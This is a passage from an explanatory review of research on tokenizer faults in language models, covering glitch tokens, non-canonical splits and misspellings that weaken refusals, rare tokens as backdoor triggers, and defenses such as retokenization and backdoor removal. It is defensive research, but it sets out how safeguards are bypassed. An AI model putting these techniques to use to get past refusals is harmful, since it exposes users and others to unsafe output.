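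Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and labeled between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's typical figure was 0.1% to 1%. Most of the increase probably comes from the definition:

| Test | What counts as failure | Typical share of the vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and Bartolo's repetition test | Probability below 1% in every prompt | 0.1–1% |
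| GlitchPatch, repetition only | The reply is not an exact copy | 7–10% |
| GlitchPatch, all three tests | The model miscopies, misspells or miscounts the letters | 12–20% |

Spelling and counting are hard for a model even when it knows a word well, because it receives an identifier rather than letters. A Google team used the phrase “spelling miracle” for the fact that models learn to spell at all, and Watkins (2023) took his title from it. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens that GlitchPatch labels as glitches fail only at counting. The number of glitch tokens reported for a model therefore means little without knowing which test was used to identify them.

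Current models still have glitch tokens. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and received a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned roughly what the token meant, but not how to write it. Finke found the token by studying gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model that uses the same tokenizer. About 936 of its tokens had very short embeddings, mostly reserved tokens and bytes that don't occur in normal text. But many of the strangest tokens, including phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short embeddings would have missed them. Claude 4 translated the Chinese phrases correctly every time, which suggests that the tokens caused the difficulty, not the phrases themselves.

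Some of the evidence for newer models is weaker. GlitchPatch lists Claude Opus 5 among the affected models and cites Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. In that post, the model receives a short message in ordinary words that seems to refer to missing text, and it invents that text. This behavior has nothing to do with an under-trained token.

In everyday use, glitch tokens seldom change the result. About 1.9% of questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token under GlitchPatch's broad definition. Repairing them changed the outcome of only 7 of the 489 questions where a repair applied. Glitch tokens matter much more when the answer depends on the exact string, as with a product name or a variable in a program. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and gave the model three such tasks for each token. The models failed at least one task for 70.7%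 of the tokens.

### How much do glitch tokens weaken refusals?

Land and Bartolo warned in 2024 that under-trained tokens might help people get around a model's safeguards, but their experiments tested whether models could repeat the tokens. Two papers from overlapping teams have since measured unsafe output, with very different results.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at USENIX Security in August, reported an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before repair and 2.87% after. The researchers found that the risk extended to commercial models and moderation systems, and they informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

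The GlitchPatch experiment followed in October. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests that each contained a glitch token. Another model judged the replies:

| Model | Unsafe before repair | After editing embeddings | After splitting the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
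| Average | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The paper says this reproduces the earlier finding. It does reproduce the direction, but 23.4% is a long way from 96.36%.

The choice of tokens probably explains much of the difference. The October experiment drew tokens at random from all those that had failed at least one of the three tests. In Mistral-7B, 29% of those tokens had failed only at counting letters, and there is little reason to expect them to affect refusals. The August paper describes "straightforward exploitation methods", which suggests that its figure measures the success rate of a deliberate attack. Both figures could therefore be correct despite the large gap between them.

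The October experiment also cut off each reply after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words of English. That is long enough to show a refusal or a cooperative opening, but usually too short for a full set of instructions, so the experiment missed any harmful content that would have come later. The two papers may also use different models and different definitions of unsafe output.

Neither starting figure measures the effect of glitch tokens alone, because models comply with some harmful requests anyway. The GlitchPatch paper doesn't report a control run of the same requests without the glitch tokens, but its repaired runs are a fairly good partial substitute. Splitting a token changes only the identifiers and leaves the text of the request the same, yet the unsafe rate fell by 17.3 points, so the way these strings were tokenized did affect the models' responses. The remaining 6.1% includes both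 requests that the models would have granted anyway and requests whose glitch tokens the repair didn't fix.

The fall from 96.36% to 2.87% supports the same conclusion, but the low rate after repair could partly reflect a disrupted attack rather than restored caution. Tokens picked because they work against a model's original embeddings will work less well after almost any change to those embeddings. In the October experiment, where nobody had picked the tokens for their effect, the same type of repair left 8.8% of replies unsafe.

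The definition of "unsafe" also matters, because a glitch token can confuse a model so badly that it neither refuses nor helps. In vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the notes of a software toolkit, two small Qwen2.5 models usually stopped refusing when they received such tokens, but produced only incoherent text in several languages. A judge that checks for refusals would label these replies unsafe, while one that checks for usable instructions would not. GlitchPatch's judge agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 replies, but the paper doesn't define "unsafe", so the agreement shows only that they applied similar standards. A rate of 96% would be alarming if most of the replies contained working instructions, and much less so if many of them were garbled.

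Moderation systems are an exception, because confusion alone can do harm there. If a filter misreads a harmful message and labels it safe, the message gets through.

Reading a token correctly and refusing correctly seem to be partly separate. On the same three models, attaching a small trained add-on fixed about 73% of glitch tokens, while editing embeddings fixed about 60%. But the add-on left 15.6% of replies unsafe, compared with 8.8% for the edited embeddings. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the embedding method's direct focus on unsafe behavior. A developer who wants to restore refusals should therefore measure them directly rather than assume they return once the model can spell the token.

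### Repairing a bad token

The August paper's repair method, GlitchEdit, replaces a bad token's embedding with a mixture of the old vector and the vectors of up to ten normal neighbors. It needs no training and doesn't slow the model down. However, it changes the weights, so a company that has tested and approved a version of the model would have to test it again. If the model has tied embeddings, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token. The neighbors' vectors may also give the token a plausible but wrong meaning.

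The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and split the glitch token into smaller tokens that the model has learned. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, but this can also break normal tokens through the chain effect described earlier. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8, but the tokenizer must form it before it can form "Infrastructure". In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rules for all glitch tokens fixed about 8,100 of them but broke about 10,300 normal ones.

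GlitchPatch avoids this by keeping all the merge rules. The tokenizer encodes the text as usual, and a separate table then replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. "Infrastructure" never triggers a replacement because its final token isn't a glitch token. Tang and colleagues chose each replacement by testing how well the model handled the candidates. These replacements fixed 85% to 89% of glitch tokens in three models, while undoing the last merge fixed 38% to 44%.

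Tang and colleagues compared four repairs on ten models, using eight A100 processors for the preparation:

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Preparation | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting activations | Values inside the network while it runs | 24.6% | 2.2 hours | About 9% |
| Editing embeddings | The rows of bad tokens | 58.4% | 4.3 hours | None |
| Trained add-on | Extra weights beside the original ones | 70.7% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
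| Splitting the token | Identifiers in the input | 85.1% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

The delay for splitting assumes that one request in ten contains a glitch token. Requests that do contain one take 0.3% to 0.7% longer.

The splitting method's developers ran this comparison, and they chose their replacements using the same kinds of tasks that it scores, though worded differently, which could bias the results in their favor. The method for correcting activations did much better in its own paper, *GlitchProber* (2024), which reports an average repair rate of 50.06% on five models. Still, splitting also did best on tasks that weren't used to choose the replacements. It raised average accuracy in answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code from 45.2% to 67.8%, while the next best repair reached 57.9%.

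Splitting doesn't work on about 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, because they are single characters or bytes with no other spelling in the vocabulary. The replacement table also fits only one version of one model. Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding it after any fine-tuning. A developer could easily forget to do this, since using the old table would not raise an error.

Splitting a glitch token also produces a non-canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues found that non-canonical splits of ordinary text could weaken refusals, whereas here they strengthened them. The two findings are compatible if refusals depend on how familiar the tokens are to the model, because splitting replaces a normal word's token with less familiar pieces but a glitch token with more familiar ones.

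Preventing under-trained tokens takes less work than any of these repairs. Land and Bartolo recommend training the tokenizer on data representative of the model's training data, processing text the same way at every stage, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. The developer can then change the vocabulary before the expensive full training run.

### Rare tokens as triggers and fingerprints

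An under-trained token is a convenient trigger for a backdoor, though it is not itself a backdoor, because nobody planted its behavior. An attacker who fine-tunes a model wants a trigger that ordinary users and testers almost never type, and whose new meaning doesn't disturb what the model has already learned. A token that the model has hardly learned meets both requirements. Later fine-tuning on ordinary text would also do little to remove the association, since the trigger doesn't occur there.

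An attacker risks having a planted token discovered, because anyone with the model can test every token in its vocabulary, as Tang and colleagues did with all 248,320 in Qwen3.8. The vulnerability scanner garak already includes an optional test with 100 suspected glitch tokens. A planted token that produced the attacker's text in every context would fail a simple repetition test, but it would be hard to distinguish from the many thousands of other failures that Tang and colleagues found, nearly all of them accidental. A trigger made of two rare tokens would be even harder to find, because Qwen3.8's vocabulary allows about 62 billion ordered pairs.

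A model's owner can use the same technique to fingerprint the model. The owner trains it to give a preset reply to a rare token, and later sends that token to a service suspected of running a copy to see whether it gives the same reply. The fingerprint is a backdoor as defined earlier, even though its purpose isn't malicious.

Glitch tokens can also act as unintended fingerprints of a model's origin. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's closed "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models, which fitted evidence from a leak that the model derived from Llama 2 70B. However, such a match is better evidence of a shared tokenizer than of shared weights. GPT-J and Phi-2 are independent models, but both fail on SolidGoldMagikarp because they use GPT-2's vocabulary. The exact pattern of failures is better evidence of shared weights, since GPT-NeoX and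 OLMo share a tokenizer but differ widely in which tokens they mishandle.

A planted fingerprint is easier to interpret but also easier to remove. Someone who copies the model can split the rare token into ordinary pieces before the network receives it, and the model will then probably not give the agreed reply. Splitting would also disable an attacker's trigger, but only if the operator knew which token to split. A repair table built from failed tests would omit any planted token that the model can copy, spell and count correctly.

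## Different tokenizations of the same text

Unlike splitting a glitch token, splitting an ordinary word into unfamiliar pieces can weaken a model's refusals. This can happen in two ways that require different kinds of access to the model, though writers often treat them as the same.

The toy vocabulary from the first section illustrates both. Its tokenizer encodes "hug" as one token. Someone who can supply token identifiers directly could send "h" and "ug" instead, which spell the same word, though the tokenizer would never split it that way. Someone who can only type could misspell the word as "huug", which the tokenizer splits into "h", "u" and "ug". Either way, the model receives several tokens instead of the one it usually receives for "hug".

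| | Same characters, different split | Altered spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | "hug" as "h" + "ug" | "huug" as "h" + "u" + "ug" |
| Access needed | Token identifiers | Text |
| Canonical split? | No | Yes, for the misspelled word |
| Does encoding the text again restore the usual token? | Yes | No |

### How much models understand

Models cope with unusual splits surprisingly well. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models 20 benchmarks with the prompts split at random or into single characters. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept:

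| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher with canonical tokens also kept more of their performance when the same text was split differently. A different split can even improve accuracy. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as in 1,234,567,890, instead of from the left.

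These benchmarks are in English, and models do worse in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered average scores by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. None of their six tasks measures refusals.

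Geh and colleagues tested how understanding changes with distance from the canonical split. They define distance as the number of new tokens needed to turn the canonical split into the other one, not counting deletions. For example, changing "p" plus "enguin" into "peng" plus "uin" takes two new tokens, so the distance is 2. They asked Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B multiple-choice questions, using 128 random splits at each distance, and accuracy fell smoothly as distance grew. They used only 15 questions, but Zheng and colleagues found the same gradual decline on their much larger set.

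### Refusals when only the split changes

Geh and colleagues then tokenized one harmful request in many random ways. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for giving a relevant answer instead of refusing. Replies to the canonical split tended to score lowest. As the splits got farther from the canonical one, Llama 3's scores rose and then fell, while OLMo 2's mostly kept rising. Because the test used a single request, it can't show how often a random split weakens a refusal.

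The main experiment used 665 requests from three datasets. Here the splits were not random, because Geh and colleagues had selected them for making a cooperative answer more likely. The table gives mean scores for the canonical split, followed by those for the selected split:

| Dataset | Requests | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.023, 0.275 | 0.020, 0.150 | 0.015, 0.214 |
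| Malicious | 100 | 0.176, 0.517 | 0.042, 0.104 | 0.036, 0.238 |
| Masterkey | 45 | 0.272, 0.451 | 0.219, 0.290 | 0.231, 0.370 |

All nine scores rose, though by very different amounts. Llama 3's score on AdvBench increased twelvefold, while Gemma 2's on Masterkey increased by about a third. Most of the mean scores are still well below 0.5, so many of the replies must have been refusals or poor answers. These figures measure a deliberate attack on small models, and random splits would presumably raise the scores less.

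A service that accepts only text blocks this attack. Geh and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that some customers need to supply tokens for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. The attack also fails against agents that read web pages, because the author of a page supplies text and the agent's own tokenizer splits it. In Geh and colleagues' tests, selected splits made planted instructions more effective, but the attacker could add tokens directly to the conversation.

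A model can also receive unusual splits when there is no attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning a vocabulary or replacing a tokenizer after training changes how the same text is split, as removing merge rules does. Nobody selects these splits for their effect on refusals, so results from random splits are a better guide to their effects than the table above, but the evidence on refusals under random splits comes from the test with one request.

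### Refusals when the spelling changes

Anyone can alter spelling without special access, and people often do so without bad intent. Many Hindi speakers mix Hindi and English in text messages, writing both in the Latin alphabet and spelling English words by sound, such as "dezain" for "design". In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) studied how this affects safety by writing 460 harmful requests in English, in a Hindi-English mix, and in the same mix with sensitive words misspelled by sound.

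| Model | Harmful replies: English | Mixed | Mixed and misspelled | Relevant replies: English | Mixed and misspelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 98% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 99% | 74% |

The relevance columns leave out refusals and give the share of the remaining replies that addressed the original request.

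Misspelling words in mixed-language prompts strengthened the attack only in the models that could process the misspelled text well. Beyond the effect of mixing languages, it raised the rate of harmful replies by 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and 29 points in Llama, which still interpreted nearly all the prompts correctly. It lowered the rate by 10 points in Gemma and 6 points in Mistral, where many more replies failed to address the prompt.

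The experiment had no version with misspelled English alone, so it can't separate the effect of misspelling from the effect of combining it with Hindi. The chat models are also old, but Aswal and Jaiswal found a similar weakness in newer image generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro.

The paper concludes that tokenization is the root cause, but the table can't establish this, because a misspelling changes the characters as well as the tokens. A model that read one letter at a time might also fail to refuse a request with misspelled words if its safety training contained only correct spellings.

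Their analysis of individual tokens is better evidence. They estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to a refusal by Llama-3-8B. Correctly spelled sensitive words contributed a lot, while the fragments of misspelled ones contributed little. However, they chose prompts where misspelling had already worked, so the analysis helps explain the successful cases but is little evidence of how common they are.

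Zheng and colleagues showed the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. It was right 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The model apparently has trouble telling unusual splits from misspellings, so findings about one probably have some bearing on the other.

### Why understanding might outlast refusal

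It may seem odd that a model can understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to refuse it. Geh and colleagues explain this by the difference between pretraining and safety training. Their argument has roughly three premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model the meaning of a word across many splits. The tokenizer produces only canonical sequences, but a huge corpus contains typos, odd spacing and related words, so the model sees the same pieces in many combinations.
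2. Safety training uses far less text, nearly all of it in ordinary spelling and canonical tokens.
3. A behavior learned from fewer forms of a word carries over less well to unfamiliar forms.

If all three are true, there should be splits that a model understands but doesn't refuse. Let u(k) be the probability that a model understands a harmful request at distance k from the canonical split, and r(k) the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The probability of a useful harmful answer is then roughly

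h(k) = u(k) · (1 − r(k))

At k = 0, r is close to 1, so h is small. At a large enough distance, the model no longer understands the request, so h is small again. If r falls faster than u, h peaks in between. In a made-up example, u and r start at 1 and 0.98, fall to 0.8 and 0.5, and end at 0.1 and 0.2, so h rises from 0.02 to 0.40 and then falls to 0.08. Llama 3's scores rose and fell like this, and Geh and colleagues also suggest that the fall came from lost meaning. The same formula fits the misspelling results, where Gemma and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies as they understood less.

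There is good evidence that models learn to understand unusual tokenizations during pretraining. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words split into unusual tokens, the pretrained version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%.

But the same work casts doubt on the third premise. Pretrained models recognized the words but answered in gibberish, apparently treating the unfamiliar splits as misspellings and imitating them. Models began to answer fluently only after supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same canonical tokens as pretraining and much less text. So at least one behavior learned in later training carries over very well to unfamiliar splits.

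Zheng and colleagues traced this to the separation between the user's message and the reply. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model without a chat template, the share of correctly spelled words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual template. A model can rely on these labels however the user's message is split into tokens, but it has to recognize what the message asks for in order to refuse a request. The third premise is therefore more plausible if it covers only behaviors that depend on recognizing particular content. This narrower version is an inference, and Zheng and colleagues did not test refusals.

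### Evidence from training data and from inside the network

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tested the explanation more directly, using altered characters in five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately fragmented prompts and found none. Their detector caught at least 99% of known cases at the strengths that matter for attacks. If the examples are representative, this result implies that fewer than about one in 10,000 is fragmented. This strongly supports the second premise for public data, although companies' private datasets may differ.

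The alterations changed the first token of the reply from a refusal to something else for 80–100% of the requests a model had refused. Only 48% of those changes led to a harmful answer, ranging from 29% to 65% across models, and the choice of judge could move such rates by up to 18 points. The first token is therefore a poor substitute for reading the whole reply. It is still a likely weak point, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026).

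To find where the refusal breaks down, Li and colleagues copied internal values between runs of the same model on different versions of a prompt. They located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers.

Aswal and Jaiswal reached a similar result by another method. They trained probes on English prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, then applied them to the mixed and misspelled versions:

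| Part of the network | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on mixed and misspelled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | About 99% | About 50% |
| Layers 7–17 | About 99% | About 99% |
| Layers 24–32 | About 99% | About 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The middle layers seem to represent an altered request much as they do the English original, but the last nine layers, about 28% of the network, do not. One would expect this if the model's understanding carries over to altered requests better than its refusal does.

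However, the late layers may still contain the information in a form that an English probe can't detect. The harmless prompts also came from a different dataset, so the probes may have learned to recognize topics as well as harm. But two quite different methods point to the same part of the network, which is reassuring.

### Training on more splits

Missing examples do not seem to be the whole problem. Li and colleagues tried to restore refusals by adding these examples when training 55 versions of their models, first with direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. In the three model families where they could make a fair comparison, no setting reliably stopped the attack across repeated runs and different sets of prompts.

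Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attack in three of the five families, but those models also refused more harmless requests, possibly because they learned to treat fragmented text itself as a warning sign instead of recognizing harmful content. Li and colleagues conclude that the missing data is necessary but not sufficient for a fix. The experiments support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since another kind of repair might work without such data. The experiments also used LoRA instead of retraining all the weights, so full safety training might do better.

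Aswal and Jaiswal had partial success without showing the model any new refusals. They froze Llama-3-8B up to layer 17 and trained the later layers to give the same output for a mixed and misspelled prompt as for its English original. On 521 automatically converted requests, the rate of harmful replies fell from 46% to 22%. Relevance stayed high, at 91%, but that measure leaves out refusals, so it can't show whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests, which was the main problem in Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

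For ordinary questions, training on varied splits works much better. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that random splits cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%. After the model was fine-tuned on varied splits, its accuracy stayed almost level as the number of splits in the test increased. It lost no accuracy on canonical text and needed no extra computation to run. The main task was about the letters inside words, where splitting matters more than usual. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that fine-tuning on varied English splits made models more robust in other languages.

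So developers can teach a model to answer correctly across many splits, but nobody has shown that they can teach it to refuse selectively across them. Geh and colleagues suggest building safety into pretraining, where the model could learn refusals from the same variety of text that teaches it meaning. *Beyond Safe Data* discusses safety training during pretraining more generally. If the three premises are right, training this way should help with unusual splits, but it would be much harder to apply to an existing model than a short round of fine-tuning.

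### Retokenization as a defense

When only the split has changed, there is a simpler defense. A service that receives token identifiers can decode them to text and encode the text again. If g is the decoder and f the encoder, the service replaces the sequence v with

v′ = f(g(v))

The tokenizer then returns the canonical split, so "h" plus "ug" becomes "hug" again. The chat model needs no retraining. Safety classifiers screen messages separately from the chat model. Their results can also depend on how a text is split, so they should receive the retokenized version too.

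Geh and colleagues say retokenization solves the problem completely only if text and identifiers correspond one to one, since otherwise decoding can lose information. They report many conflicting pairs, meaning pairs of identifiers that decode to the same string:

| Tokenizer | Conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 8,381 |
| OLMo 2 | 121,995 |
| Llama 3 | 309,862 |

They don't explain how they counted, and the numbers are easy to misread. Llama 3's count is more than twice the size of its vocabulary. This is possible because n tokens that decode to the same string form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one large group can produce a very high count.

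Incomplete characters probably account for most of the pairs. Tokenizers often include tokens for single bytes or other fragments of a character, which aren't valid text on their own. Software often shows invalid bytes as a replacement character (*UTF-8 Plumbing*, 2025), so many different fragments look identical if someone decodes the vocabulary one token at a time.

The totals fit this explanation well. Of the 256 possible byte values, 128 are never a complete character in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The tokens for those 128 bytes alone would form 8,128 pairs, or 97% of Gemma 2's total. A group of 494 tokens would form 121,771 pairs, nearly all of OLMo 2's total, and a group of 787 would form 309,291, nearly all of Llama 3's. If this explanation is right, the conflicts involve only about 0.6% of Llama 3's vocabulary. But this is an inference from the totals, and some conflicts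 must have other causes.

The conflicts also matter less for security than one would expect from the totals. Whatever token identifiers an attacker supplies, the encoder returns the canonical split of the decoded text, so the attacker's chosen split is lost. A one-to-one mapping would guarantee that legitimate input stays unchanged. For example, when a message contains an emoji made of several byte tokens, software that decodes the whole sequence joins the bytes and recovers the emoji, while software that decodes each token separately may produce a row of replacement characters.

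Other losses come from Unicode normalization, unknown characters and the handling of spaces. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures how often a text is exactly the same after encoding and decoding, and what share of its characters change. If many texts change but very few characters do, that suggests a small, systematic change such as normalization. A high character error rate suggests a more serious fault. An operator could run such tests before relying on retokenization.

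Decoding a message and encoding the text again with default settings could also create a real control token. This would usually happen if the message contained ordinary tokens that spell the marker for a system turn, so the service should retokenize with a defense such as nameless tokenization. Retokenizing a model's own output can cause other faults in training software.

Retokenization does not defend against altered spelling, because the misspelled word is already in its canonical tokenization. A spelling corrector might help, but it would also change names, program code and the everyday writing of people who spell "design" as "dezain".

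The defense against selected splits returns a prompt to its canonical split, but an older defense with the same name does nearly the opposite. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed skipping a random share of the merge rules, which moves the whole prompt away from its canonical split by dividing the text more finely. This defense was meant to stop attacks that add a specially chosen string to a request, on the theory that such strings depend on exact combinations of tokens. Random splitting might disrupt an added string but weaken the refusal of a plainly worded harmful request, so an operator would need to test both cases.

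### Token splitting against backdoors

Splitting words can also help remove a backdoor trained into a model. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) retrains infected models on ordinary text with some of the words cut in two, keeping the correct labels. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, unlike an operator who splits a planted token before it reaches the model. In a second stage, the original infected model learns to imitate the retrained model's attention patterns.

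They tested BERT models that classify movie reviews as positive or negative. One of the three attacks, EP, works by changing the embedding of a single word. The table gives the attacks' success rates on SST-2, a set of short reviews:

| Attack | No defense | Retrained on clean text | Retrained on split text | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 89.9% | 65.0% | 33.4% | 9.7% |
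| LWP | 94.4% | 93.4% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| EP | 95.2% | 93.8% | 38.4% | 12.8% |

Retraining on clean text barely affected two of the attacks, so the splitting clearly contributed. The full method lowered accuracy on reviews without a trigger by at most about two points. Ding and colleagues say splitting gave the best protection of five ways to alter the training text, but in their results a method called EDA did better against BadNets, cutting the attack's success rate to 27.2%.

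The "token splitting" here inserts a space into a word, so "stirring" becomes "st irring". This changes the characters as well as the tokens, so it is a form of altered spelling. It isn't evidence that tokenizing the same text differently would remove a backdoor.

The method also needs a fair amount of clean data, 20% of the original training set in these experiments. All three attacks used words as triggers, and Ding and colleagues leave whole-sentence triggers to later work. A chat model with a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic would be a much harder test, since splitting words leaves the date or topic recognizable.

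## Tokenizer faults introduced by accident

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how an error in a separate experiment added a space to the chat template for Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. With one space after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model often answered harmful requests that it normally refused.

### One space at the end of a template

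To see how common this was, Lin and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to 14 open models, with and without the extra space:

| Model | Harmful replies, usual template | With one extra space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
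| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The space had almost no effect on Llama 2 and Llama 3. With the space, the rate of harmful replies from the other open models ranged from 21% to 100%, but Falcon already answered most of the requests without it, and MPT's increase of six harmful replies could be due to chance. The test counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A manual check of 80 replies agreed with this method on 74. The space did not increase harmful replies from two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though some other single characters did.

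Merge rules usually join a space to the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 web documents, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers tested. The proposed explanation is that a model learns this pattern, so it may begin its reply with "1" and continue with a numbered list instead of refusing.

This explanation fits some models much better than others. The extra space raised the share of replies that began with a number from 0% to 98% for Guanaco-7B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 82% for Vicuna-7B. But the original Llama began every reply with whitespace in both conditions, and the extra space still raised its rate of harmful replies from 1% to 92%.

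The tokenizer can't be the whole cause either, because Llama 2 uses the same one as Vicuna and Guanaco. Llama 2 normally begins every reply with a space token, so the faulty template may only have supplied a token that the model would have written anyway. Lin and colleagues suspect that a step in its fine-tuning caused this. They fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, one with a space token added in front of each example. That copy gave harmful replies to 23% of the requests, compared with 99% for the other, but it was still vulnerable to other characters. Lin and colleagues don't explain the Llama 3 result separately.

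Chatbot users can't normally cause this fault by typing a space, because the template puts more text after their message. The risk is mainly for people who write templates by hand, which was often necessary because only five of the model families in the study included a chat template with their files on Hugging Face. The models are now old, and the study doesn't report that any developer released a fix, but an operator can delete the space from the template.

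### Tokens that text can't reach

Land and Bartolo also looked for unreachable tokens, which a tokenizer never produces from text, and traced several to configuration errors.

The Gemma and Yi tokenizers split HTML tags into pieces before they could match the tags to their reserved tokens. Gemma's team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. 01.AI, which develops Yi, advised people not to use the "fast" version of its tokenizer. Hugging Face's library has offered many tokenizers in fast and slow versions, which are supposed to produce the same tokens.

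OLMo had more than 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, apparently because added tokens for multiple spaces took precedence over them. One of OLMo's developers traced part of the problem to a change in version 0.14 of Hugging Face's tokenizers library. Many of the unreachable tokens seem to have occurred in OLMo's training data, so the model probably learned to process some whitespace as tokens that its tokenizer no longer produces.

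Command R had far more unreachable tokens, over 1,400 manually added emojis, but they probably did less harm. The model had never trained on these tokens, so it presumably learned emojis split into smaller tokens, just as it receives them in use. The unreachable tokens mainly waste space in the vocabulary.

StableLM2's developers changed its tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens unreachable. A configuration error left them reachable in the slow version of the tokenizer, so it could encode numbers as tokens the model had not been trained on. The developers fixed this by disabling the slow version.

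StarCoder2's tokenizer has no vocabulary entry for the byte 0xF1 and replaces it with the end-of-text control token. Text can therefore produce a control token without containing its marker. Ordinary text should rarely do this, because UTF-8 uses 0xF1 only for code points that Unicode hasn't assigned to any character.

Land and Bartolo did not test refusals in any of these cases. A model never receives an unreachable token, so any effect on safety would have to come from the tokens that replace it. HTML tags and line breaks seem less likely to affect a refusal than the words of a request.

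### Llama 3 files with the wrong pre-tokenizer

Many people run models on their own computers with llama.cpp, which requires converting the developer's files to the GGUF format. In April 2024, soon after Meta released Llama 3, users found that converted copies of the model split text incorrectly. The GGUF files had no field for the type of pre-tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks, and llama.cpp did not yet support the one Llama 3 used.

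The symptom users discussed was bad arithmetic. "What is 3333+777?" had become an informal test for the fault, and in *GGUF*, 3thn asked whether one converted model could answer it. In *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?*, a user reported that a converted Llama 3 answered 11110 instead of 4110. Zheng and colleagues found that the way a long number is divided can strongly affect arithmetic, and the pre-tokenizer helps determine that division. But the user later found that the chat template also mattered, so this wrong answer can't be attributed to the pre-tokenizer alone.

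The repair, llama.cpp's *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024), added Llama 3's splitting rules, a field in GGUF files for the pre-tokenizer type, and a more prominent warning for older files. Updating the program did not fix existing files, which still lacked the new field. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod noted that many compressed copies of Llama 3 had this problem and quoted the warning that quality would suffer and that users should consider regenerating the model.

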